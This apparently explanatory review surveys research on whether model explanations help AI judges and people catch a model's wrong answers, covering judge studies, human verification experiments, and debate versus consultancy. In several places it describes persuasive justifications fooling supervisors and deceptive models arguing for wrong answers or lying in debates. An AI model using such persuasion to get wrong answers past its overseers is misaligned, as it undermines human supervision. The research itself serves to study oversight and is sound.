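Cai and colleagues used the filler as one of two controls to test whether any text would have the same effect. It consisted of general remarks about examining the image carefully and weighing the relevant details, with no specifics. It made the judges very slightly stricter.

In the other control, the reasoning came from a different question of the same kind. For example, a judge might see a question about national income with an explanation about rates of disease. The judges now rejected 74.5% of the wrong answers but also 54.0% of the right ones. Their discriminability again did not clearly change.

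The judges therefore read the explanations closely enough to notice whether they supported the answer, which a judge can check from the text alone. Checking whether an explanation is true requires looking at the image, and the judges do not seem to have done that carefully enough.

Explanations written to persuade lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 points, about as much as ordinary justifications did. Three models rated how much persuasive language each version contained, and their ratings were unrelated to how well it worked, so a search for manipulative wording would miss most of the problem.

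Tu and colleagues investigated what judges respond to by adding four true but irrelevant statements to reasoning traces. One was that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. When the statements came at the start of the trace, the share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted fell from 91% to 61%, and GPT-4o's fell from 49% to 18%. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24% to 1%, although 44.8% of the answers were right.

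The same statements usually reduced acceptance less when they came at the end of the trace, where Qwen3-8B still accepted 86% of answers and GPT-4o 39%. Making some of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100, tended to reduce acceptance further. Adding more false statements did not reliably increase the effect.

Tu and colleagues conclude that both weak and strong judges can notice problems in a trace if the problems are obvious enough. That is true, but the judges here were noticing odd sentences that the experimenters had inserted, which were not evidence that the answer was wrong. A judge that relies on how smoothly an answer reads will accept wrong answers that read well and reject correct ones that read awkwardly.

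Real evidence can mislead judges too. In the set about everyday scenes, Cai and colleagues drew a red box on the image around whatever object the answer named. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with a justification, and 50.3% with a justification and the box. The judges could see that the object in the box was there, but it wasn't the object the question asked about. The tenant in the lease example would make the same mistake by confirming that a clause existed without asking whether it settled the matter.

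The layout also affects how much explanations raise judges' ratings of wrong answers. Cai and colleagues usually showed judges the answer and the explanation in separate fields, and in that layout explanations raised six open models' ratings of wrong answers by about 14 points out of 100. When they combined the two into one response, as chatbots normally do, the rise was 20 to 23 points.

### Do better models write more useful explanations?

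As models improve, their explanations might become more useful to a judge, or only more convincing. Zhu and colleagues studied this in April 2026 with the balanced score described earlier, which they call *v*<sub>bal</sub>. Their raters were three small models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Raters judged each answer twice, first without the justification and then with it. The score is their accuracy on the second verdict, averaged over four groups based on whether the answer was right and whether the first verdict was correct. Raters had a short scratchpad for the first verdict but had to give the second immediately.

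These are the accuracies in the four cells for the finished version of Tulu3.1-8B, an open model, on school arithmetic:

| | First verdict correct | First verdict incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 0.974 | 0.897 |
| Answer is wrong | 0.830 | 0.656 |

Their average, 0.839, is *v*<sub>bal</sub>. The 0.656 in the table means that raters who had first accepted a wrong answer rejected it about two thirds of the time after seeing the justification. The 0.830 means that raters who had first rejected a wrong answer switched to accepting it about one time in six after seeing the justification, though losing the scratchpad may also have contributed.

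Zhu and colleagues chose this procedure because it came closest to how people judged. The 19 students in their experiment did slightly worse with justifications than without, but each judged only eight answers per condition, so the difference is about four verdicts in total.

The researchers measured agreement between students and AI raters on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.07 when the raters saw only the answer and replied at once, 0.48 when they had a scratchpad, and 0.50 when they saw the justification. The two higher figures show moderate agreement, and all three come only from mathematics, so they are not much evidence that these raters can stand in for people on factual questions.

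Zhu and colleagues tracked two open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, as they were trained first on example responses and then on preferences. Tulu solved 32% of the arithmetic problems before either stage, when it had only been trained to predict text, and its justifications scored 0.74. Training on examples raised these figures to 66% and 0.85. By the end of training, it solved 88% of the problems, but its justifications scored 0.84.

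The pattern was similar on the other tests. After training on examples, both models' accuracy kept rising on all four tests, while *v*<sub>bal</sub> changed by less than 0.05.

When raters had correctly rejected a wrong answer on their own, they were less likely to stick to that verdict if the justification came from the model trained on preferences. This was true of both models on all four tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every response more fluent, including the wrong ones, and so removes signs of error that raters could have used.

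Another possible cause is that training changes which questions a model gets wrong. A better model no longer makes mistakes on easy questions, so its remaining errors are on harder ones. Raters might miss more of these errors even if the model's writing is no more persuasive than before.

The same problem affects a comparison of seven models, in which the more accurate ones generally scored lower. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, OLMo2-7B was right 56% of the time and scored 0.654, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 83% of the time and scored 0.563. Raters who had correctly rejected one of DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers reversed their verdict nearly three quarters of the time after seeing the justification.

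A supervisor misses the errors whether they became harder to spot or the writing became more convincing, so the cause may not matter much to the supervisor. But it matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because changing the writing style would help only if the writing was at fault.

Some of these scores also rest on very few errors. Each test had 200 questions, so DeepSeek-V3, which was right on 98.5% of the MATH500 problems, left only three wrong answers to judge. Llama4-Maverick left about 19, and it had the highest score of the seven models on that test even though it was right 90% of the time. The same finished model can also get different scores in different experiments. Tulu's justifications for school arithmetic scored 0.839, 0.788 and 0.757 in three comparisons, so gaps of a few hundredths between experiments mean little.

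### Attempts to help judges catch more errors

The simplest remedy is to warn the judge. Cai and colleagues tested this with ten judges, which rejected 40.2% of wrong answers without explanations but 24.4% when they read persuasive ones. Adding a sentence to the instructions warning that the explanation might bias them or might be persuasive raised the rejection rate to only about 25%.

Telling the judges to be conservative about accepting answers worked best, raising the share of wrong answers they rejected to 30.4%. It also made them reject more right answers. The effect varied widely between judges. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 26% to 49%, while InternVL3.5-8B's fell by one percentage point.

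Telling judges to work out their own answer first raised the average to 27.5%. This is weak evidence against the approach, because the judges had nowhere to work out an answer. They could output only a single letter, and the experimenters had set their reasoning to the lowest available level.

The alternative is to change the explanation. Zhu and colleagues had Tulu3.1-8B rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in more formal prose, or in fewer words, without changing the answers. On school arithmetic, all three styles lowered the scores of all three models tested, but on the other tests the effects were small and mixed. Numbered steps may make an explanation easier to follow, but they add no evidence.

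Expressing doubt didn't help much either. Zhu and colleagues ranked responses by the model's confidence, using three measures that included its stated confidence, and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. In most cases, it was best to hedge every response or none, and the gain was usually less than 0.02. If the model's confidence had shown which answers were doubtful, hedging only those would have worked best. A supervisor can't learn much from a hedge if the model would be just as likely to hedge a right answer.

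Two other methods gave larger gains. In the first, *reflect-and-rephrase*, the rewriting model compares several responses from the model to the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the justification to point out the doubtful steps. On the two mathematics tests, this raised *v*<sub>bal</sub> for all three models, by 0.024 to 0.083. With Tulu's arithmetic answers, the share of earlier false acceptances that raters corrected rose from 42% to 61%.

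Reflect-and-rephrase relies on the model making different mistakes on different attempts. If it makes the same mistake every time, the rewriting model has no disagreement between the responses to point out. The method also failed on factual questions, lowering the scores of two of the three models on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used *oracle-rephrase*. The rewriting model breaks the justification into separate claims, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, labels each one as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The rewriting model then adds a visible note after each doubtful claim. This raised *v*<sub>bal</sub> for all three models, by 0.045 to 0.086 on MMLU and by 0.026 to 0.069 on TruthfulQA.

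It is unsurprising that the notes helped, because a stronger model had identified the false claims for the raters. A supervisor with access to such a model could ask it whether the answer was right. If the model under supervision is the strongest one available, there is no stronger model to check its claims. Even with the notes, raters corrected only about half of the cases where they had accepted Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers on MMLU.

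Both methods rewrite an explanation after the model has given its answer. Prover-verifier training is instead meant to make the model write checkable explanations from the start.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the judge's ability. In the image study, seeing explanations lowered the share of wrong answers that the open judges rejected by about 20 points. The share fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial judges and did not fall for the other two. But the effect seems to depend on the gap in ability between the judge and the model that wrote the explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the reasoning traces of an 8-billion-parameter model but was badly misled by those of DeepSeek-V3.1. An experiment in which a strong judge reads a weak model's explanations can therefore make supervision look safer than it would be with a weak judge and a strong model.

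A judge can also miss wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 133 of the 180 image questions by itself. On 96 of the 180, the answer it had to judge was wrong. Even if all 47 of its own mistakes were among those 96, it would have caught at least 49 wrong answers by comparing each one with its own answer. As a judge, it caught 39 without an explanation and about 30 with one.

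One likely reason is that the judges had little chance to reason. Tu and colleagues did not let them reason before answering, Cai and colleagues kept their reasoning to a minimum in the main experiment, and Zhu and colleagues asked for immediate verdicts on answers that came with justifications. When Cai and colleagues had six open judges reason step by step first, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points, compared with about 14 without that reasoning. But these were fairly small models, and none of the three studies tested the strongest judges with their full reasoning switched on, which is how people now use such models for difficult work. Newer models have also overtaken the judges in these studies, such as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

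The kind of task affects what a judge can check. In mathematics, a judge can redo a calculation without knowing the answer. A justification for a factual answer often rests on further facts, which a judge that doesn't know the answer may not know either. When Zhu and colleagues gave raters justifications for Tulu's wrong answers, the raters rejected 61% of those they had earlier accepted on competition mathematics, but only 32% on MMLU.

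But a judge can benefit from checkable steps only if it is good enough to find the faulty one. Qwen3-14B could redo the steps, yet it accepted 61 of 70 wrong competition answers. Those answers came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that solved about 85% of the problems, so its remaining errors were probably hard to find. Tulu, which got half of the problems wrong, probably made more obvious mistakes.

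Another weakness of the explanations in the image study was that GPT-5.4 mini wrote the later justifications after being given an answer and told to explain why it was the answer. It could do this equally well for right and wrong answers, so a good justification was almost no evidence that the answer was right. Comparing the justification with the image could have helped the judge, but without that comparison there was no reason for its discriminability to improve, and on average it didn't.

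## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

People usually answer hard questions better with a model's help, but this doesn't show that they catch its mistakes, because someone who accepts every answer from a better-informed model will also improve. Better evidence would be a person and a model together doing better than the model alone, which few experiments have found.

### People who could question the model

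Bowman and colleagues did find it in 2022. Their participants could ask a chatbot whatever they liked, reset it and ask again, whereas the AI judges in the previous section read a fixed explanation once. Four people answered 100 exam questions with the chatbot's help and another 100 without it. Four others did the same with questions about the long stories.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
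|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The model's row shows its best results, which it got when it wrote out its reasoning twenty times and a second model picked the best attempt. When it answered directly, it scored 57% and 59%.

The participants said they learned to trust the chatbot's facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions and background before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them early on. Others reset the chatbot and asked about each option separately, as true or false, to see whether it contradicted itself. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

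The chatbot also made participants more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified. When the four participants' combined vote was at maximum confidence, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible because these people knew too little about the subject to object.

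### Catching errors or filling gaps?

In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts of these conversations. On the exam questions, longer conversations tended to end in worse answers, though they might have ended in better ones if questioning the chatbot had exposed its errors. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

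Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole gain. If participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, they would score 57% alone, which matches their actual score. If they instead took the model's direct answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right 57% of the time, they would score about 76%. They actually scored 75%.

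The calculation is generous, since a model probably does worse than usual on questions that people find hard. The transcripts don't establish whether the questioning helped, either. People ask more about difficult questions and get more of them wrong whatever method they use, so long conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if the questioning helped.

The story questions are better evidence that people were checking. Participants didn't have time to read a whole story, so they could rarely have known the answer already, but they could search the story for a quotation or name that the chatbot had mentioned. The length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy.

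The distinction matters because people can fill gaps in the model's knowledge only while they know things it doesn't. On questions beyond their own knowledge, they are trusting the model.

### Questions that people can't answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would be little help. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a first guess, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They could not look anything up. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

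Participants scored about 55% on average before talking to GPT-3.5 and 71% afterwards. They would have scored about 75% if they had simply asked it and accepted its answer. The difference is small but statistically significant.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, and 72 of them got it right. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had argued for the right answer this time. In another 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, or was right by accident. In the other 40, the participant drew out a contradiction or pieced together the right answer from several replies. Questioning the model therefore helped participants correct about one wrong answer in five.

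Half the participants first read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each possible answer. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference too small to rule out chance. But on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, those who had read the arguments did clearly better, and they didn't seem to make more mistakes on the rest. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. A promised bonus of £6 for good questioning made no detectable difference.

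### Looking up the model's claims

Participants in that experiment had about seven minutes per question and could consult only the model. For their main study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

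About half the participants also received a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, the list included looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that differed between the options.

Overall, participants with the list of suggestions scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. In the first of two waves of participants, the list made people slightly but significantly worse, at 72% against 74%. In the second wave, Recchia and colleagues paid $15 extra for each right answer, and the difference disappeared. The list failed to help partly because many of the suggestions were poor. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions would help a layperson find the right answer.

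Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Ten other people did the same research without seeing anything from GPT-4, and they also scored 73% overall. Their individual scores varied far more. Two of them got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had GPT-4's answers, while another two got 50% and 58%. GPT-4 may have helped the weak researchers and held back the strong ones, but ten people are too few to be sure.

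The most worrying result is that people were, on average, more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they learned something from the research, but their confidence in wrong answers should have fallen.

Participants' notes on their reasoning show that many took a lack of objections to an answer as support for it. On a legal question where Option B was correct, one participant wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

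That inference is sometimes reasonable. Suppose 20 minutes of searching would expose 30% of wrong answers and would never count against a right one. Someone who is initially 75% sure an answer is right and finds nothing wrong should become about 81% sure. But their confidence should drop to zero on the 30% of wrong answers that the search exposes, so their average confidence across all wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%. If research tells people anything and they weigh it correctly, it can't make them more confident in wrong answers on average. These participants must have given too much weight to supporting evidence or too little to contrary evidence.

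Automation bias and confirmation bias could both produce this. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, evidence for what one already believes. A supervisor with automation bias might accept the lease answer without opening the lease. One with confirmation bias might read the lease carefully, find clause 14(b), and stop there. Asking people to do more research counters automation bias but may worsen confirmation bias.

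People in the experiment also had good reason to defer to the model. They lacked the training to judge the questions, they knew the model was usually right, and in the second wave they earned more for each right answer. Agreeing was a sensible way to earn the bonus, even though it catches no errors. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias might not appear with expert judges or easier questions.

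### Explanations against sources

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compares how well people judge claims when they read a model's explanation and when they read the sources it came from. Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true, and half of the claims were false. The claims came from a collection whose contributors had tried to write claims that would fool a reader. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

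Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, or a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs. Each explanation included a verdict on whether the claim was true, and 78% of these verdicts were right.

People were right 59% of the time when they saw only the claim, 74% with the explanation, and 73% with the paragraphs. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the paragraphs.

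When ChatGPT was wrong, participants who saw its explanation got only 35% of the claims right, fewer than people who had seen no evidence. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation had looked convincing, or that they had trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

Si and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they showed people two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. In the second, they showed the original explanation together with the paragraphs. This table splits the results by whether ChatGPT's original verdict was right. The last column is calculated from the other two, counting agreement with that verdict as accepting an answer.

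| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

Showing both sides made people less willing to agree with ChatGPT but no better at telling when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on ChatGPT's mistakes but fell from 87% to 73% on everything else, and *d′* hardly changed. Because ChatGPT was usually right, their overall accuracy fell to about 69%.

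Reading arguments both for and against a claim may not help people judge it. For example, one false claim put Joe Torre third on the list of baseball managers with the most wins. The explanation against the claim correctly said he was fifth, the one in favour said he was third, and both cited Wikipedia. A reader without the Wikipedia article can only choose the explanation that sounds better, which is how participants most often decided.

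Adding the paragraphs to the explanation didn't clearly help either. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they must have been reading the paragraphs, yet they went along with 57% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. Those who saw the paragraphs alone came to the same wrong conclusion 46% of the time. Each row covers only 16 people, who each saw four or five wrong verdicts, so gaps of this size could be chance, but the drop to 35% is much too large for that.

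None of the groups was clearly more accurate than someone who agreed with ChatGPT every time, who would have scored 78%.

### Is checking too much work, or impossible?

Many studies from before chatbots reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that these gains appeared only where the AI alone did better than both the person alone and the person working with the AI. An explanation that merely persuaded people to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it was right, would have produced the same gains.

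Two papers from 2023 try to identify when explanations do more than that. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the work of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many won't bother. On this view, explanations have failed because researchers tested them on tasks where explanations saved almost no work, such as guessing the calories in a meal from a photograph.

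In one test of this, participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw the route. Solving a maze that size is slow, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is fairly quick. When the experimenters gave the same route in words ("left, up, right" and so on), people accepted as many wrong exits as they did with no explanation. The words contained enough information to find the fault, but following them was tedious.

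Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the fault obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. In another experiment, paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also led them to accept fewer wrong answers, with or without the highlighted route. So people can resist a wrong answer when it is easy to check or they have a good reason to make the effort.

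Fok and Weld (2023) are more pessimistic in *In Search of Verifiability*, where they argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation can do this. For example, the explanation for an AI system's prediction that a defendant will reoffend might list age and past convictions as the factors given the most weight. This tells a judge how the system made its prediction, but the judge can't use it to confirm that the defendant will reoffend. For the same reason, Fok and Weld think that whether the explanation is faithful is largely irrelevant to such decisions.

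They support this with a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of the tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either one alone. The pair did so in only three of the other 24 tasks. In those three, the pair also beat either one alone when people saw only the AI's advice and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

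The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published. Some of their choices are debatable. They count written arguments about a long document as unverifiable but Bowman and colleagues' conversations about long stories as verifiable. In another of the five tasks, people chatted with a model about multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and their gain might again have come from already knowing some of the answers.

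*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a later paper, proposes that researchers avoid this problem by naming the exact decision an explanation is meant to support, then calculating the range of performance the task allows. They would then know before running an experiment whether the explanation could help.

### Where the two accounts agree

Both papers use the maze as an example of an explanation that works. The reader can check the given route instead of searching for one, much as they could check two factors by multiplying them instead of having to find them. Both papers also predict that explanations add little when the person can already do the task, as with the small mazes and with Zhu and colleagues' students, who judged competition mathematics no better with justifications than without.

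A better layout or a larger reward should fix the problem if people miss mistakes because checking an explanation takes too much effort, but neither will help if the answer can't be verified from the explanation.

The later experiments fit Fok and Weld's argument somewhat better. In the study with online research, people had 20 minutes per question and some had a substantial bonus at stake, yet they did no better than if they had deferred to the model. Si and colleagues' participants took the time to read the paragraphs but still accepted most of the wrong verdicts. The mazes show that effort matters, but the effort people made in these two studies wasn't enough.

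Still, verifiability is a spectrum, as Fok and Weld themselves say. A lawyer could take a few minutes to check an answer on the law of evidence that a layperson couldn't check in an hour. The Wikipedia paragraphs contained everything needed to settle about four claims in five, but the reader had to find the right sentences and interpret them correctly. Making that easier is a matter of reducing the effort of checking, as Vasconcelos and colleagues say.

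An explanation can also make it easier to skip checking. Unlike source material, a fluent paragraph that opens with a verdict gives readers a reason to stop there. That may be why ChatGPT's explanations saved so much time.

Another advantage of the maze is that every wrong answer came with a visible fault. The experimenters made sure of this, though in a real maze it is automatic because no legal route leads to a wrong exit. But a model arguing about a lease or a diagnosis can give a wrong answer in which every statement is true and the mistake lies in something it left out. Even in a maze, a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the exit is wrong, because another route could lead there.

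### How sure do people think the model is?

People tend to trust answers too much when they can't check them. Experiments led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models' answers are (UC Irvine, 2025).

Steyvers separates two problems. The *calibration gap* is the difference between how confident a model is in an answer and how confident people are in it after reading the model's explanation. If a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being right but writes in an assured tone, readers might put the chance at 90%. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well people can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones and how well the model's own confidence separates them. If the model has information about which of its answers are doubtful, its ordinary explanations leave some of it out.

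According to UC Irvine, adjusting the explanations helped people gauge the model's uncertainty and better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Readers only have to notice how sure the model sounds, which is much easier than checking the answer. But this can work only where the model's confidence is informative. Zhu and colleagues gained very little when they made a model's least confident answers sound uncertain to AI raters. It also can't help with answers the model is confidently wrong about, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to catch.

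### Will this get easier or harder with better models?

The experiments by Bowman and colleagues, Recchia and colleagues, and Si and colleagues used chatbots from 2022 and 2023, and current models are far more capable. Some of the ways people caught errors probably depended on those chatbots being weak.

Explanations most clearly help people catch a mistake when they contradict themselves. This was the most common reason Si and colleagues' participants correctly overruled an explanation, accounting for 41% of cases. For instance, ChatGPT called a claim about the burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave facts that showed it was true. Many of the successes with GPT-3.5 also came from noticing that it had contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently mistaken or good at deceiving.

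People's own knowledge will also help less with stronger models. Someone who knows 43% of the answers can catch many mistakes if the model gets many of those questions wrong, but very few if it gets nearly all of them right.

Better models also raise the score that people have to beat. A model that is right 95% of the time gives 19 right answers for each wrong one, and a person can improve on it only by rejecting more wrong answers than right ones. Someone who rejects only 5% of the right answers would have to catch nearly all the errors to do as well as the model alone.

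Checks like the one in the maze don't have these weaknesses. However capable the model is, a route to the wrong exit has to cross a wall, and a person can look for the crossing without knowing anything the model doesn't know.

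## Should the supervisor hear only the side the model chose?

A supervisor usually gets more right answers if the model chooses which side to argue for, because a capable model usually chooses the right one. But when the model chooses wrongly, the supervisor tends to accept the wrong answer too, unless someone argues against it.

### The argument for letting the model choose

Early studies of debate compared it with assigned consultancy, in which the model argues for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed open consultancy as a better method and a fairer comparison for debate.

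Roger argued that training could keep a model's choice of side honest, even if the model has more knowledge than its supervisor and may be trying to deceive them. Developers would reward the model whenever its answer and justification convinced the supervisor. If the truth is easier to argue for, a deceptive model must still argue for the truth to earn the reward.

Let *c*<sub>c</sub> be how convincing the best case for the right answer is, and *c*<sub>i</sub> how convincing the best case for the wrong answer is. A model that knows both numbers, and wants only to convince, picks the right answer exactly when *c*<sub>c</sub> is greater than *c*<sub>i</sub>. Assigned consultancy can beat a coin toss only under the same condition. If the two numbers are the chances that the supervisor accepts each case, and rejecting one answer means choosing the other, the accuracy of assigned consultancy is

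½ + ½(*c*<sub>c</sub> − *c*<sub>i</sub>)

Suppose the case for the right answer convinces the supervisor 80% of the time and the case for the wrong answer 60% of the time. Under assigned consultancy, the supervisor is right in 80% of the runs where the model argues for the right answer and 40% of the runs where it argues for the wrong one, which averages 60%. Under open consultancy, the model always argues for the right answer because that case is more convincing. If the two figures were swapped, it would always argue for the wrong one.

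| Accuracy | Right case convinces 80%, wrong case 60% | Right case convinces 60%, wrong case 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 60% | 40% |
| Open consultancy, accepting the model's choice | 100% | 0% |
| Open consultancy, supervisor decides | 80% | 20% |

The middle row shows Roger's proposal. The supervisor's verdicts are used during training, but afterwards the user takes whichever answer the trained model picks. In later experiments, the supervisor decides, as in the bottom row.

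If the truth is the easier side to argue on nine questions out of ten, accepting the model's choice gives 90% accuracy, letting the supervisor decide gives 74%, and assigned consultancy gives 58%. Letting the supervisor decide is less accurate than accepting the model's choice because the supervisor's verdict doesn't depend on whether that choice is right. The model always argues for the easier side, which convinces the supervisor 80% of the time, so the supervisor accepts 80% of the model's right choices and 80% of its wrong ones.

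If the cases for the right and wrong answers are equally convincing, a deceptive model can always choose the wrong answer and be just as persuasive, whereas under assigned consultancy the model still argues for the right answer half the time. Roger replied that anyone who knew they were in this position should toss a coin instead of asking an AI.

Roger also argued that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate. Suppose the best argument for the right answer is slightly more convincing on average, but how convincing the supervisor finds any given argument is mostly luck. If the averages differ by a fifth of the standard deviation of that luck, a supervisor who hears both sides and picks the more convincing one is right only about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, a model that can't predict the luck does best by always arguing for the right answer, so its choice is always right. This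 assumes that hearing the two arguments together doesn't change how convincing either one is, which Roger called somewhat unrealistic.

Another advantage of letting the model choose its side is that it can work out the answer before committing to one. If a problem needs a long calculation whose result is hard to predict, a model with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation honestly, since half the time the result would support the other side.

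Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on questions about a hidden story, if the model had been through this kind of training.

### Objections

Akbir Khan, who had led a large experiment on debate, objected that with only one speaker, nothing ensures that *c*<sub>c</sub> is greater than *c*<sub>i</sub>. His example was whether the square root of 3 is rational, meaning that it equals a fraction of two whole numbers. A model could write a plausible argument for either answer, and a non-expert who heard only one argument would accept it. In a debate, the judge can compare the two arguments and can accept only one.

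Khan therefore rejected the idea that an argument has a fixed power to convince. The same argument may persuade a judge who hears it alone but not one who has heard an opponent's reply. Khan also noted that when the wrong answer is easier to argue for, assigned consultancy is safer than open consultancy, because a deceptive model that can choose its side will mislead whenever it can. In the example above, assigned consultancy leads to the right answer 40% of the time in this situation, and open consultancy never does.

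Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable models, largely because it matters how each side responds to the other's arguments. But Roger considered it a question for experiments when this starts to matter and on which tasks. Roger also expected supervisors to be able to recognise and exclude the kinds of question on which their judgment was worthless.

That last hope looks optimistic. In the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, people became more confident in a model's wrong answers after 20 minutes of research, so they had trouble recognising when their judgment was failing.

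Another researcher welcomed open consultancy as a comparison for debate but worried that supervisors would stop paying attention once the model was usually right. Developers might then concentrate supervision on the questions the model gets wrong, which would push the share of wrong answers among supervised questions back towards half.

Without adding a second speaker, a supervisor can make the right answer easier to argue for by accepting only answers that pass checks, such as the random test of a conference schedule that Zhang and colleagues propose. But most experiments on debate deal with claims that have no such checks.

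### Is the truth easier to argue for?

Two experiments with assigned sides measured how much more convincing the right answer is. Both used questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read, and each question had one right and one wrong answer.

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to argue and judge. The judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. In other sessions, GPT-4 did the arguing.

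In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI models for all the arguing. For their strongest speakers, they had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. People and AI models served as judges.

| Who argued | Who judged | No help | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
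|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The formula for assigned consultancy turns these accuracies into gaps between *c*<sub>c</sub> and *c*<sub>i</sub>. For the people judging GPT-4-Turbo, 78% accuracy means that the case for the right answer convinced them 56 percentage points more often than the case for the wrong one. For the AI judge, the gap was only 8 points. The right answer was easier to argue for on average with both kinds of judge, but the AI judge's gap was so small that it probably found the wrong answer's case at least as convincing on many questions.

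Skilled liars also narrowed the gap. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. GPT-4 lied so badly that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Judges who caught it in a clumsy lie knew its answer was wrong, but they could never be sure when it was being honest. Today's models are probably much better liars than GPT-4 was in 2023.

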